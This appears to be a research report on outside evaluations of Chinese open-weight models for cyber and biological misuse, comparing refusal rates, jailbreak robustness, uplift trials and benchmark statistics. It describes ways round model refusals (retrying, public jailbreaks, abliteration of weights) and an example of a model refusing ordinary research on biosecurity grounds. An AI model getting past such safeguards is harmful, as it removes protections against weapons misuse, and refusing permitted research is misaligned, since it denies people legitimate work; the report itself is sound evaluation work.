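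On AISI's 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill such as finding a software vulnerability, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far in this simulation than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when new. V4 Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this kind of task, though AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

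| Evaluator | Tasks | V4 Pro's estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning benchmarks | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |

These estimates come from the same institute and cover the same field, but they differ because the tasks differ. AISI rightly concluded that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its results. Its study gives no corresponding lag for chemistry or biology.

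AISI also noted that its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. V4 Pro's safeguards hardly interfered with the testing, since the model refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### Possible reasons for the missing results

CAISI did not explain in either evaluation why it published no results on biological misuse. A lack of authority is an unlikely reason. Melissa Hopkins writes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI a role in biosecurity. Under the plan, CAISI is to evaluate advanced AI systems for national security risks together with agencies that have expertise in biological risks.

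The details of the mandate may still have influenced what CAISI tested. The provision that mentions expertise in biological risks concerns evaluations done in partnership with AI developers. A separate provision covers the AI systems of America's adversaries, with an emphasis on security vulnerabilities, foreign influence, adoption and international competition. CAISI's published work on K2 Thinking, which includes measurements of censorship and downloads, closely fits those priorities. But the plan, as Hopkins describes it, does not prevent CAISI from testing a Chinese model for biological misuse.

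CAISI or another agency may have run biology tests and kept the results private. The plan calls for joint work with national security agencies, so this is possible, but there is no public evidence of it for either model. Hopkins describes CAISI's own role as leading unclassified evaluations. Some results can also be published when other material is kept secret. In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI published how often models answered its biology questions but kept the questions private. That test scored compliance and detail, not accuracy. An accuracy score would be more sensitive because an attacker could use it to choose a model.

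Cost is another plausible reason. Hopkins warned that CAISI would struggle to sustain dozens of slow, expensive biosecurity evaluations, and advised it to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that monitoring AI developments and running evaluations would cost CAISI $13.7 million. It put the cost of all CAISI's assigned tasks, including computing power and contractors, at up to $84 million. These estimates do not show that CAISI dropped a biology test for lack of money. A shortage of funds would explain the absence of a trial with human participants better than the absence of a much cheaper question set.

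## GLM-5.2: two outside tests of how it handles sensitive biology questions

Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the model on 8 July and published the assessment on 17 July. Unlike CAISI's evaluations of K2 Thinking and V4 Pro, this one included a biology test. SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks that summer. CAISI found that the model answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models it tested, while SaferAI found that it refused nothing. These findings are compatible, but neither shows how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

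Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.AI in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. It designed GLM-5.2 for programming and long agent tasks. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the model works only with text and can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The software developer Simon Willison titled a post about it *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

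### What Z.AI reported

CAISI noted what Z.AI, the model's developer, had published on each area it tested. Z.AI had described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found no results from Z.AI on cyber capabilities, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Z.AI also published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch.

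Z.AI may have tested the model privately, but it published nothing comparable to Moonshot's pass rates for a group of topics that included biological weapons. This is surprising because Z.AI jointly published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for worst-case assessment of open-weight models. In August, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

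### How CAISI scored the answers

CAISI wrote its own set of "sensitive biological queries" and kept them private. It disclosed that a similar set on cyber misuse contained 30 requests, but did not give the number of biology queries or list their topics. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this kind of secrecy may keep hazardous information from spreading, but it makes a test's quality harder for outsiders to verify.

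AI models graded whether each response fully complied with the request, and CAISI reported the share that did. CAISI also measured how detailed each response was. It had a marking guide for each question with keywords relevant to the request, and it calculated the percentage of those keywords that appeared in the response. The detail score is useful because a model can agree to help and then say very little.

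Neither score measured accuracy. A laboratory protocol could score well for detail even if every quantity in it was wrong, and a single wrong step can ruin the result.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It still complied "at a much higher rate" than the American models, and its responses contained more of the relevant detail. CAISI showed the rates in charts but gave no percentages in the text, so readers can rank the models from the text but can't precisely estimate the gaps between them.

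CAISI also repeated the questions with publicly available jailbreaks. These often made GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, and CAISI described the model as "moderately robust" to them. R1 had done much worse against jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own tests. However, CAISI's result covers only public jailbreaks, and an attacker could write new ones for GLM-5.2.

### Why the result is a lower bound

CAISI called its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure how easily someone can misuse the model "through prompting alone". They don't cover methods such as abliteration, which edits the model's weights so that it refuses less. The results are a lower bound on how readily the model can be made to answer, but not on the harm it could cause, because its answers may be wrong.

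CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters, to match what people get when they host the model themselves. It warned that tests run through Z.AI's service or another company's could give different results, especially for safeguards. A hosting company can add a filter or standing instructions, and the test would then partly measure that company's choices. Running the weights privately also keeps an evaluator's secret questions from the developer.

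CAISI ran a copy of the model compressed to eight bits per number, apparently the same version that Z.AI serves to its users. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.AI's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test. This makes a serious technical fault unlikely, but these tests don't show whether compression changed the model's refusals.

### The comparison with American models

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus with their public safeguards, including any classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or answers) the developer had added. GLM-5.2 had only the refusals that Z.AI had trained into it. The comparison is a fair measure of what an ordinary user can get from each model, but it does not show which company trained its model to refuse more.

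A later test of an OpenAI model shows how much the classifiers can matter. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model with different safeguards. One early version, with the biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening that suppliers run on synthetic DNA orders. Every version with the full public safeguards refused all of these requests. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them even without the classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only the public version, it would have missed the weakness in the underlying model.

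Some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may therefore come from classifiers, which developers cannot enforce on open-weight models once they are released. CAISI did not publish biology results for the American models without their classifiers, so it is unknown how much of the gap the classifiers explain.

### SaferAI's evaluation

The Next Web, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, wrote that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

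The lag is the more unusual finding, because the other published estimates for GLM-5.2 do not cover biology separately. CAISI matched the model's overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber. SaferAI's estimate is in the same range, but The Next Web reported it for cyber and biology together and gave no scores. A combined estimate does not show whether GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in biology than in cyber.

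Refusals can also distort a comparison of capability. Suppose a closed model refuses 40 of 100 biology questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 54 per cent if refusals count as errors and 90 per cent if they are left out. An open model that answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right is 26 points ahead by the first method and 10 points behind by the second. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

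Evaluators handle refusals in different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers GLM-5.2 and other open models, reports refusals separately for one biology test and leaves them out of the accuracy figure. For three others, it counts any response that does not match the correct answer as wrong. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals as a separate outcome throughout. CAISI switched off the American models' classifiers for its capability tests. The Next Web did not explain how SaferAI handled refusals. If SaferAI counted them as errors, GLM-5.2 would have looked closer to Claude than it was.

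SaferAI also takes a side in the debate over open models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". This is a reason to want the tasks and scores behind the count of refusals, though it does not make the count wrong.

### How both findings can be true

The two organisations asked different things of the model and counted different outcomes.

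| | CAISI | SaferAI, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Sensitive biology questions | Dual-use biology tasks |
| Outcome | Full compliance and relevant detail | Refusals |
| Copy tested | Downloaded weights without filters | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2's result | Complied less than other Chinese models, more than American ones | Refused none |

The most important difference is probably the type of request. A model trained to refuse responds to signs of harmful intent, and a dual-use task may contain none. CAISI saw this effect in its cyber tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI had written to have a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it never refused during 10 tasks that required it to build a working attack on a piece of software, with up to 300 messages for each. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive cyber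 work when the request is not openly malicious. The same may well be true in biology, though CAISI did not run an equivalent pair of biology tests.

Different scoring methods could produce the same pattern even with identical questions, because a model can comply less than its rivals without refusing anything. If a model answered 12 of 20 questions in full and gave vague or partial answers to the other eight, its compliance rate by CAISI's measure would be 60 per cent, but a count of refusals would be zero.

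What a lack of refusals means also depends on whether SaferAI tested Z.AI's hosted service or the downloaded weights. If it used the hosted service, any filters there also let the tasks through, which would be a more serious criticism of Z.AI because the company controls the service and can change it. If it ran the downloaded weights, its result doesn't show how the service would respond. Timing can matter too, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, as SecureBio notes in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

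A count of zero also means little without the number of tasks. If a model refuses none of 10 tasks, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, because a model with that rate would refuse none of 10 about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

With 100 tasks, the corresponding limit is about 3 per cent. The Next Web did not report how many biology tasks SaferAI used, so readers cannot tell which of these cases is closer to the actual test.

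A third test, reported in *BioTIER* (2026), supports CAISI's ranking. GLM-5.2 scored higher than the other Chinese open-weight models on refusing hazardous requests, but well below the leading closed models.

### Does a low refusal rate mean a high risk?

The Next Web's article treats GLM-5.2's lack of refusals as a sign of danger. That conclusion needs at least one further fact, which is whether the answers are right. In biology and medicine, as *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* puts it, the gap between "sounds right" and "is right" matters more than almost anywhere else. A rough formula separates the two parts:

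useful answers = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose Model A, a hypothetical model, answers 90 per cent of dangerous questions and gets 30 per cent of those answers right, so it gives a useful answer 27 per cent of the time. Model B, also hypothetical, answers only 40 per cent but gets 80 per cent of those answers right, so it gives a useful answer 32 per cent of the time. Model B is slightly more useful to an attacker even though it refuses far more often.

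Once someone removes the refusals, both models answer everything. If their accuracy stays the same, model A gives useful answers 30 per cent of the time and model B 80 per cent. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 50, and a refusal test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful an open-weight model is to someone able to modify it.

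The evidence on GLM-5.2 lacks a measure of its accuracy on dangerous biology. Indirect evidence suggests that the model is quite knowledgeable. CAISI found it about level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA's general science questions, and SaferAI placed it within months of the leading models. The concern is therefore reasonable, but it is based more on these signs of capability than on the refusal counts.

There is also a case for answering dual-use questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026) describes how a researcher and his colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models about a technique for breaking open human cells in patient samples, used when studying the microbes in those samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model answered. Quick marked the answers and gave the highest score, 85 per cent, to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek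 V4 Pro, compared with 75 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The example shows that a refusal can block ordinary research without making anyone safer, though one prompt and one marker cannot establish which models are better at biology.

CAISI does not mention any harmless questions in its description of its biology test, so the results do not show how much legitimate work the American models also refused. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, by contrast, sorts its 542 prompts into three tiers: topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, risky topics that should be open to verified researchers, and harmless biology that should be open to everyone.

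The middle tier is a particular problem for open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can verify a researcher's identity before unlocking certain answers. Z.AI cannot check who has downloaded GLM-5.2, so it must train the model either to refuse everyone, including researchers, or to answer everyone. If SaferAI's dual-use tasks resembled this middle tier, refusing none of them may have been defensible for scientists but risky for the public.

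### Why default behaviour still matters

Refusals can still be a real obstacle for people who can't remove them or run the model themselves. Abliteration takes some technical skill, and running a model as large as GLM-5.2 takes expensive hardware (CAISI used Nvidia's data-centre chips). People without that skill or hardware will probably use the model through an app or a hosting company, in the form the company provides. They may also have the most to gain from its help, because an experienced virologist already knows much of what it could explain.

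The obstacle shrinks once someone else publishes a copy without refusals. The protection from the original refusals therefore depends on how easily people can find and use such a copy. Neither CAISI nor SaferAI measured this.

Default behaviour matters more directly for companies that host unmodified copies, because without an added filter their customers get roughly the behaviour that CAISI measured, including the higher rate of compliance with sensitive biology questions. A host can add its own protection. The Next Web mentions Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

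For skilled users, the most informative test would measure the accuracy of a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, while for everyone else, the most informative test would send sensitive questions to the hosted services they use. CAISI's biology test did neither, because it used unmodified weights on private servers and did not score accuracy.

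## Kimi K3: a cyber assessment before the weights were public and a biology trial afterwards

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own website, apps and API, and published the weights eleven days later. Between those dates, while outsiders could test the model and Moonshot could still change its plans, the British and American government institutes jointly assessed K3's cyber capabilities. They did not assess biology. Later in the year, the American company Reflection ran a trial with human participants that compared K3 with its own open-weight model, Beam. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help towards a biological weapon, but the trial was too small to show that and had no group working without a model.

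### Eleven days between launch and weights

The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), said the full weights would be released by 27 July. The model's download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown on 25 July. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that Moonshot officially released the weights on 27 July, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) linked to the 1.56-terabyte download that day. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the date as 26 July. Time zones may explain the difference, because a release early on 27 July in Beijing would have fallen on 26 July in Europe and America.

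Moonshot had not yet released the weights on 23 July, so a worrying test result that day could have led it to delay the release. Neither government institute can order a Chinese company to do this, so any delay would have depended on Moonshot taking the result seriously.

Eleven days is long enough to test a model on a set of biology questions. Running several hundred questions takes a day or two, and other models can grade most of the answers. A large trial with human participants takes much longer because they need to be recruited, supervised and scored. An evaluator with a question set ready could have published a capability score and a refusal rate before 27 July, but not a good estimate of uplift.

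K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends linked systems of 64 or more AI chips, so most users will depend on a hosting company to run it.

### The joint cyber assessment

The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cyber. But in AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

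The institutes called these results preliminary. They said they ran only a selective set of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. K3's overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks from more areas of cyber, so K3's rating has a wider margin of error.

The remark about hosting explains why there were few cyber tests, but the institutes gave no reason for the lack of a biology test. CAISI had a suitable set of questions from its test of GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology requests, which it finished on 8 July. It ran that test on its own cloud servers, using the downloaded weights. K3's weights were still unpublished, so the same questions would probably have had to pass through servers run by Moonshot or one of its partners, which could then have read them.

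Secrecy is a plausible but incomplete explanation for leaving biology out. The institutes said they had used private as well as public benchmarks on K3, so they were evidently willing to run some unpublished tests on it. They may have considered biology questions more sensitive, or had too little time. The assessment had a cyber remit and may never have been meant to cover biology.

From 27 July, the institutes could download K3 and test it privately, which removed any risk of exposing the questions. AISI had already said it would run its fuller cyber tests on K3 once the weights were public. AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it still covered only cyber. AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other fields from its earlier cyber work, and for the same reason these results can't replace a biology test.

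### What Moonshot published about biological risk

Moonshot's launch post lists three limitations of K3. The model can become unstable if software fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it, it may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and it is less pleasant to use than the leading American models. None of these limitations relates to biology, weapons or deliberate misuse.

The post advertises K3's ability to do scientific research. In an astrophysics example, the model reviewed more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code in about two hours. Moonshot estimated that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks. The ability to read a literature critically and turn it into a working procedure is useful in any science, including the dangerous parts of biology. The post reports no tests in those areas.

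The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which accompanies the weights, compares K3 with five other models on dozens of benchmarks for reasoning, coding, office work and vision. The benchmark closest to biology is GPQA Diamond, a general science test that DeepSeek had also used for R1. K3 scored 93.5 per cent on it. The card reports no test of dangerous biological knowledge and no refusal rate for biology requests.

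Moonshot released a technical report with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes the report as 47 pages covering architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation. Safety isn't on that list, though the evaluation pages could still cover it. Neither K3's launch post nor its model card contains even the kind of grouped pass rates that Moonshot published for K2.

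The licence offers little protection against the use of K3 to make weapons. Moonshot AI allows anyone to modify the model, including by fine-tuning, provided that they comply with the law, and sets no specific restriction on weapons. Most of the licence's conditions concern commercial use and attribution. A company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could use those agreements to require large hosts to filter dangerous requests, but the licence does not require such filtering. The licence would also be practically unenforceable against someone using a private copy to make a weapon.

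### What a test of the hosted model might have measured

Moonshot's service might also have blocked the questions in a biology test during the eleven days. The evidence is *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a self-published study by one person dated 10 August. Agarwal tested K3 through Moonshot's own service and through Together, a cloud company that hosted the official weights without a filter.

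One of Agarwal's tests was the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge that is not itself considered too dangerous to publish. Agarwal classed the questions as benign, but Moonshot's service returned empty answers to 93.1 per cent of them. He attributed these to a filter rather than the model. An evaluator who counted them as wrong would have concluded that K3 knew almost nothing about the subject. Elsewhere, Agarwal reports that K3 scored 88.9 per cent, higher than the three other models he tested.

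The same pattern appeared in a general test of refusals. On Together's copy, K3 refused 4.0 per cent of harmless prompts and 86.5 per cent of unsafe ones. Through Moonshot's service, the figures were 70 and 98 per cent. A commercial product is unlikely to filter out 70 per cent of harmless requests, so some of the empty answers may have had a technical cause. Agarwal also ran K3 with extended reasoning on Moonshot's service but without it on Together's.

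These numbers need independent checking. Agarwal published the three comparison models' individual answers on this test but not K3's, so readers cannot recalculate K3's score. Moonshot had not replied to his request for comment when he published.

If the finding about the filter is even roughly right, evaluators who ran a biology test through Moonshot's ordinary service in July would have learned little about the weights released on 27 July. They would have needed Moonshot to switch the filter off for them, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5.

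Agarwal's study also illustrates the control over access that Moonshot gave up when it published the weights. Agarwal used OpenAI's models in the biology tests, both as test subjects and to grade answers, and OpenAI later revoked his access key for prohibited biological use. This hindered a legitimate evaluator, but it would also have hindered an attacker.

### Reflection's trial with 20 participants

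Reflection tested whether a pre-launch version of Beam helped novices more than K3 did. An outside company recruited people with no scientific or technical education and no schooling beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used K3 at its highest reasoning setting. Reflection excluded one other person, who did not finish. Participants saw only code names for the models, so they did not know which one they were using.

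Each participant had five hours to write a plan relating to a historical pandemic virus, with help only from the assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work. A subject-matter expert scored the plans against 14 weighted items, each marked pass or fail. These items made up 80 per cent of the final score, and the other 20 per cent depended on how far the plan progressed through the necessary stages in order. The designers left several important items out of the marking guide so that it would not become a source of dangerous information.

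| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants scoring above zero | 2 | 1 |

The means suggest that K3 was far more helpful, but one person accounts for most of the difference. That participant scored 56, about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's combined total of 66. The mean of the other nine was:

(66 − 56) ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1

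Dropping the best result from only one group would make the comparison unfair. The calculation shows only that the 6.2-point gap depends on a single plan, and that the gap might have been small or reversed if that participant had been given Beam.

Counting how many people scored at all removes the influence of the size of the top score. Three of the 20 participants scored above zero, two with K3 and one with Beam. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that at least two of the three would be in the Kimi group is:

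[C(10,2) × C(10,1) + C(10,3)] ÷ C(20,3) = 570 ÷ 1,140 = 0.5

Here C(10,2) is the number of ways to choose two people out of ten. The one-sided p-value is 0.5, so a split at least this favourable to K3 would occur half the time by chance. A test that uses the scores themselves gives a smaller but still unpersuasive figure. If the 20 scores were shuffled at random between the groups, K3 would come out ahead by at least 6.2 points about 24 per cent of the time.

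Reflection acknowledged that its result was not statistically significant and that one outlier had a large effect on it. It still described the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, and used it as one input in judging how much risk Beam would add. For the difference in the share of people who scored, a 95 per cent confidence interval suited to small samples runs from 24 percentage points higher with Beam to 42 points higher with K3. The trial therefore can't rule out that Beam is considerably more helpful than K3.

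### Does the trial show that neither model gives material uplift?

Reflection had no group working without a model, so it measured only one of the two success rates needed to calculate uplift. K3's measured uplift would be zero if two of ten similar people had scored with an ordinary search engine, and 20 percentage points if none had.

The low scores show that the task was hard for most novices under these conditions. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, so the test can't detect moderate help from a model. A model could help someone who knew nothing get several items nearly right, and the plan would still score zero. Partial credit, or an easier task on which people without a model could be expected to score, might have made the results more informative.

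Even the share of K3 users who can score is very uncertain, because two out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. The median hides the outcome that matters most for security, since a weapons programme needs only one successful person. The participant who scored 56 had no scientific education and only five hours. This result makes it harder to defend a claim that K3 gives no material help, although nobody tested whether the plan would work and the participant may have been unusually capable.

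Refusals could explain some of the zeros. Reflection did not publish a count of refusals during the trial, so it is unclear how many participants failed because the model declined to help and how many because its help was poor. In Reflection's separate refusal test, Beam declined 64.6 per cent of high-risk biology requests and K3 declined at most 35.9 per cent. If the same difference held in the trial, refusals would have reduced Beam's scores more than K3's.

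Beam's apparent advantage might therefore shrink or disappear once someone removed the refusals. Reflection did not describe testing either model with its refusals removed, so the trial measured what novices could get from the models with their safety training intact.

The result has other limitations. Participants could not combine the model with the internet, as a real user would, and had only five hours, both of which would tend to lower the scores. In its account, Reflection does not say whether participants were randomly assigned or whether the expert knew which model had produced each plan. The company also had an interest in the outcome because it had built one of the two models.

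The data fit a narrower conclusion, that most people without scientific training who relied on one of these models for five hours did not write a plan that passed any item on the marking guide. Reflection described the study as one piece of evidence and said it had begun work on laboratory trials for more capable models.

### A larger trial in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues reported a much stronger test in February 2026, though of older models. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models available in mid-2025 or the internet without AI. The participants did real laboratory tasks that together represented a virology workflow. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

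| | Reflection | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 153 |
| Comparison | Kimi K3 with Beam | AI models with the internet |
| Group without AI models | No | Yes |
| Task | Written plan | Laboratory work |
| Main result | Mean score of 6.6 with K3, 0.4 with Beam | 5.2% completed the workflow with AI, 6.6% without |

On the main outcome, the group with AI models did slightly worse, with 4 of 77 people finishing compared with 5 of 76 in the group without them. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −9 to +6 points. So few people finished in either group that even a trial of this size could easily have missed a real effect. If AI models had truly doubled the completion rate, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

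The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely.

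The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not allow most novices to complete this kind of work, though a modest benefit remains quite possible. Models that did very well on biology exams produced no clear improvement when people had to handle cells and equipment. This is a reason not to read too much into the one high score in Reflection's trial, since someone with a good written plan may still fail at the laboratory work.

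But the result cannot be assumed to hold for K3, which was not in the trial and came out about a year after the models that were. Nor does it support Reflection's conclusion. A direct test would give people a harmless laboratory task and compare those using K3, preferably a copy with its refusals removed, with those using only the internet. It would need many more people than either trial had. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 participants in each group. Since 27 July 2026, any group with enough money and hardware has been able to run such a trial on its own servers without Moonshot's permission.

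## What comparisons across many open models found

Evaluators mostly tested Chinese open-weight models one or two at a time, with different questions and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. Reflection, the company that compared Kimi K3 with its own model Beam in a small human trial, also ran 13 open models, eight of them Chinese, on the same biology tests. The best of the Chinese models scored far above specialist biologists who took the same tests, and none of the eight refused more than 36 per cent of high-risk biology requests. SecureBio, whose tests Reflection used, had already found low refusal rates among Chinese models.

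The comparison gives biology scores for models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, that CAISI had evaluated without publishing biology scores. It is much less useful for deciding which model is the most dangerous, because the tests are small and strong models now routinely beat the human experts on them.

### One set-up for 13 models

The Chinese models were Kimi K3 and K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The others were Beam, Inkling 1T, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

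Reflection used each model's recommended settings and highest reasoning effort, and ran every test three times. On the knowledge questions, the models had no tools and saw no worked examples. This common set-up is the comparison's main strength. Scores from two different evaluators may differ because of the models, the questions or the software around the models, and using one set-up removed much of that uncertainty.

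Small technical details can still distort a score. The answer format that Reflection's software gave models included a dollar sign as part of a placeholder. Some models copied the sign literally, and the scoring program treated their answers as missing. Reflection corrected this for every model before marking.

### What the knowledge tests measure

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in molecular biology, biochemistry and cell biology. None of this is specific to weapons, but anyone working with a pathogen would need much of it.

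World-Class Biology is harder. Models write free-form answers to research scenarios in which they must interpret experimental findings and combine knowledge from several fields. SecureBio describes it as a test of very rare expert-level knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology. Its questions have possible dual uses, but its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI judges this test substantially more informative about real-world biological risk than WMDP, the public question set on which one researcher had recorded 88.9 per cent for K3. This is partly because the virology test targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually pick up in the lab and rarely write down. Reflection used only the 107 text-only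 questions. The other 172 require images, so the scores do not show how well the models would interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

Of the four, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is the most closely related to biological weapons. It covers practical laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Highest score | Kimi K3 | Beam |
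|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 60.0% | 61.0% |

The expert reference scores are defined differently across the tests. In virology, the reference of 21.1 per cent is the experts' score on the text questions. For molecular biology and human pathogens, it is a score above the median expert's, and for World-Class Biology, a score above the experts' mean. The experts in molecular biology and human pathogens answered only questions matched to their own specialities, while the models answered every question, so the comparison, if anything, favours the experts.

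CAISI's biology test did not score the accuracy of GLM-5.2's answers, and these results partly fill that gap. GLM-5.2 came first in virology and scored 60.7 per cent on human pathogens, almost double the expert reference. Its answers to dangerous questions are therefore harder to dismiss as fluent but wrong, although neither test measures accuracy on CAISI's questions.

V4 Pro scored 52.0 per cent in virology, level with Beam, and 38.2 per cent on World-Class Biology. Reflection tested no closed models, so its results do not show whether V4 Pro lags in biology by more or less than the eight months CAISI estimated for its overall capability.

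### Why 50 per cent is a high score

Three of the tests use exact-match scoring, which is stricter than ordinary multiple choice. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect one to receive any credit. If at least one statement is correct, a random guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being right on a question with four statements and 1 in 1,023 on one with ten.

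Strict scoring also magnifies differences between test-takers. Suppose every question had seven statements, and errors on them were independent. Someone who judged 80 per cent of individual statements correctly would get about 21 per cent of the questions right, while someone who judged 92 per cent correctly would get about 56 per cent:

0.80^7 ≈ 0.21

0.92^7 ≈ 0.56

These results are close to the expert reference and GLM-5.2's score in virology, so a gap of 35 percentage points on the test could come from a gap of about 12 points on individual statements. The calculation is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and errors tend to cluster. It shows that a model can score more than double the experts' result without knowing twice as much. The model's advantage would still be considerable, since it makes fewer than half as many mistakes in this example.

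### Most of the rankings are too close to call

A test is a sample of the questions that its designers could have written, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. For a model that scores near 50 per cent on the 107 virology questions, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 107) ≈ 0.095

The margin of error on a 107-question test is about 9.5 percentage points either way. Running the test three times measures a model's score on those questions more precisely but adds no new questions. Treating the three runs as 321 separate questions would shrink the margin to about 5.5 points and make the result look more certain than it is.

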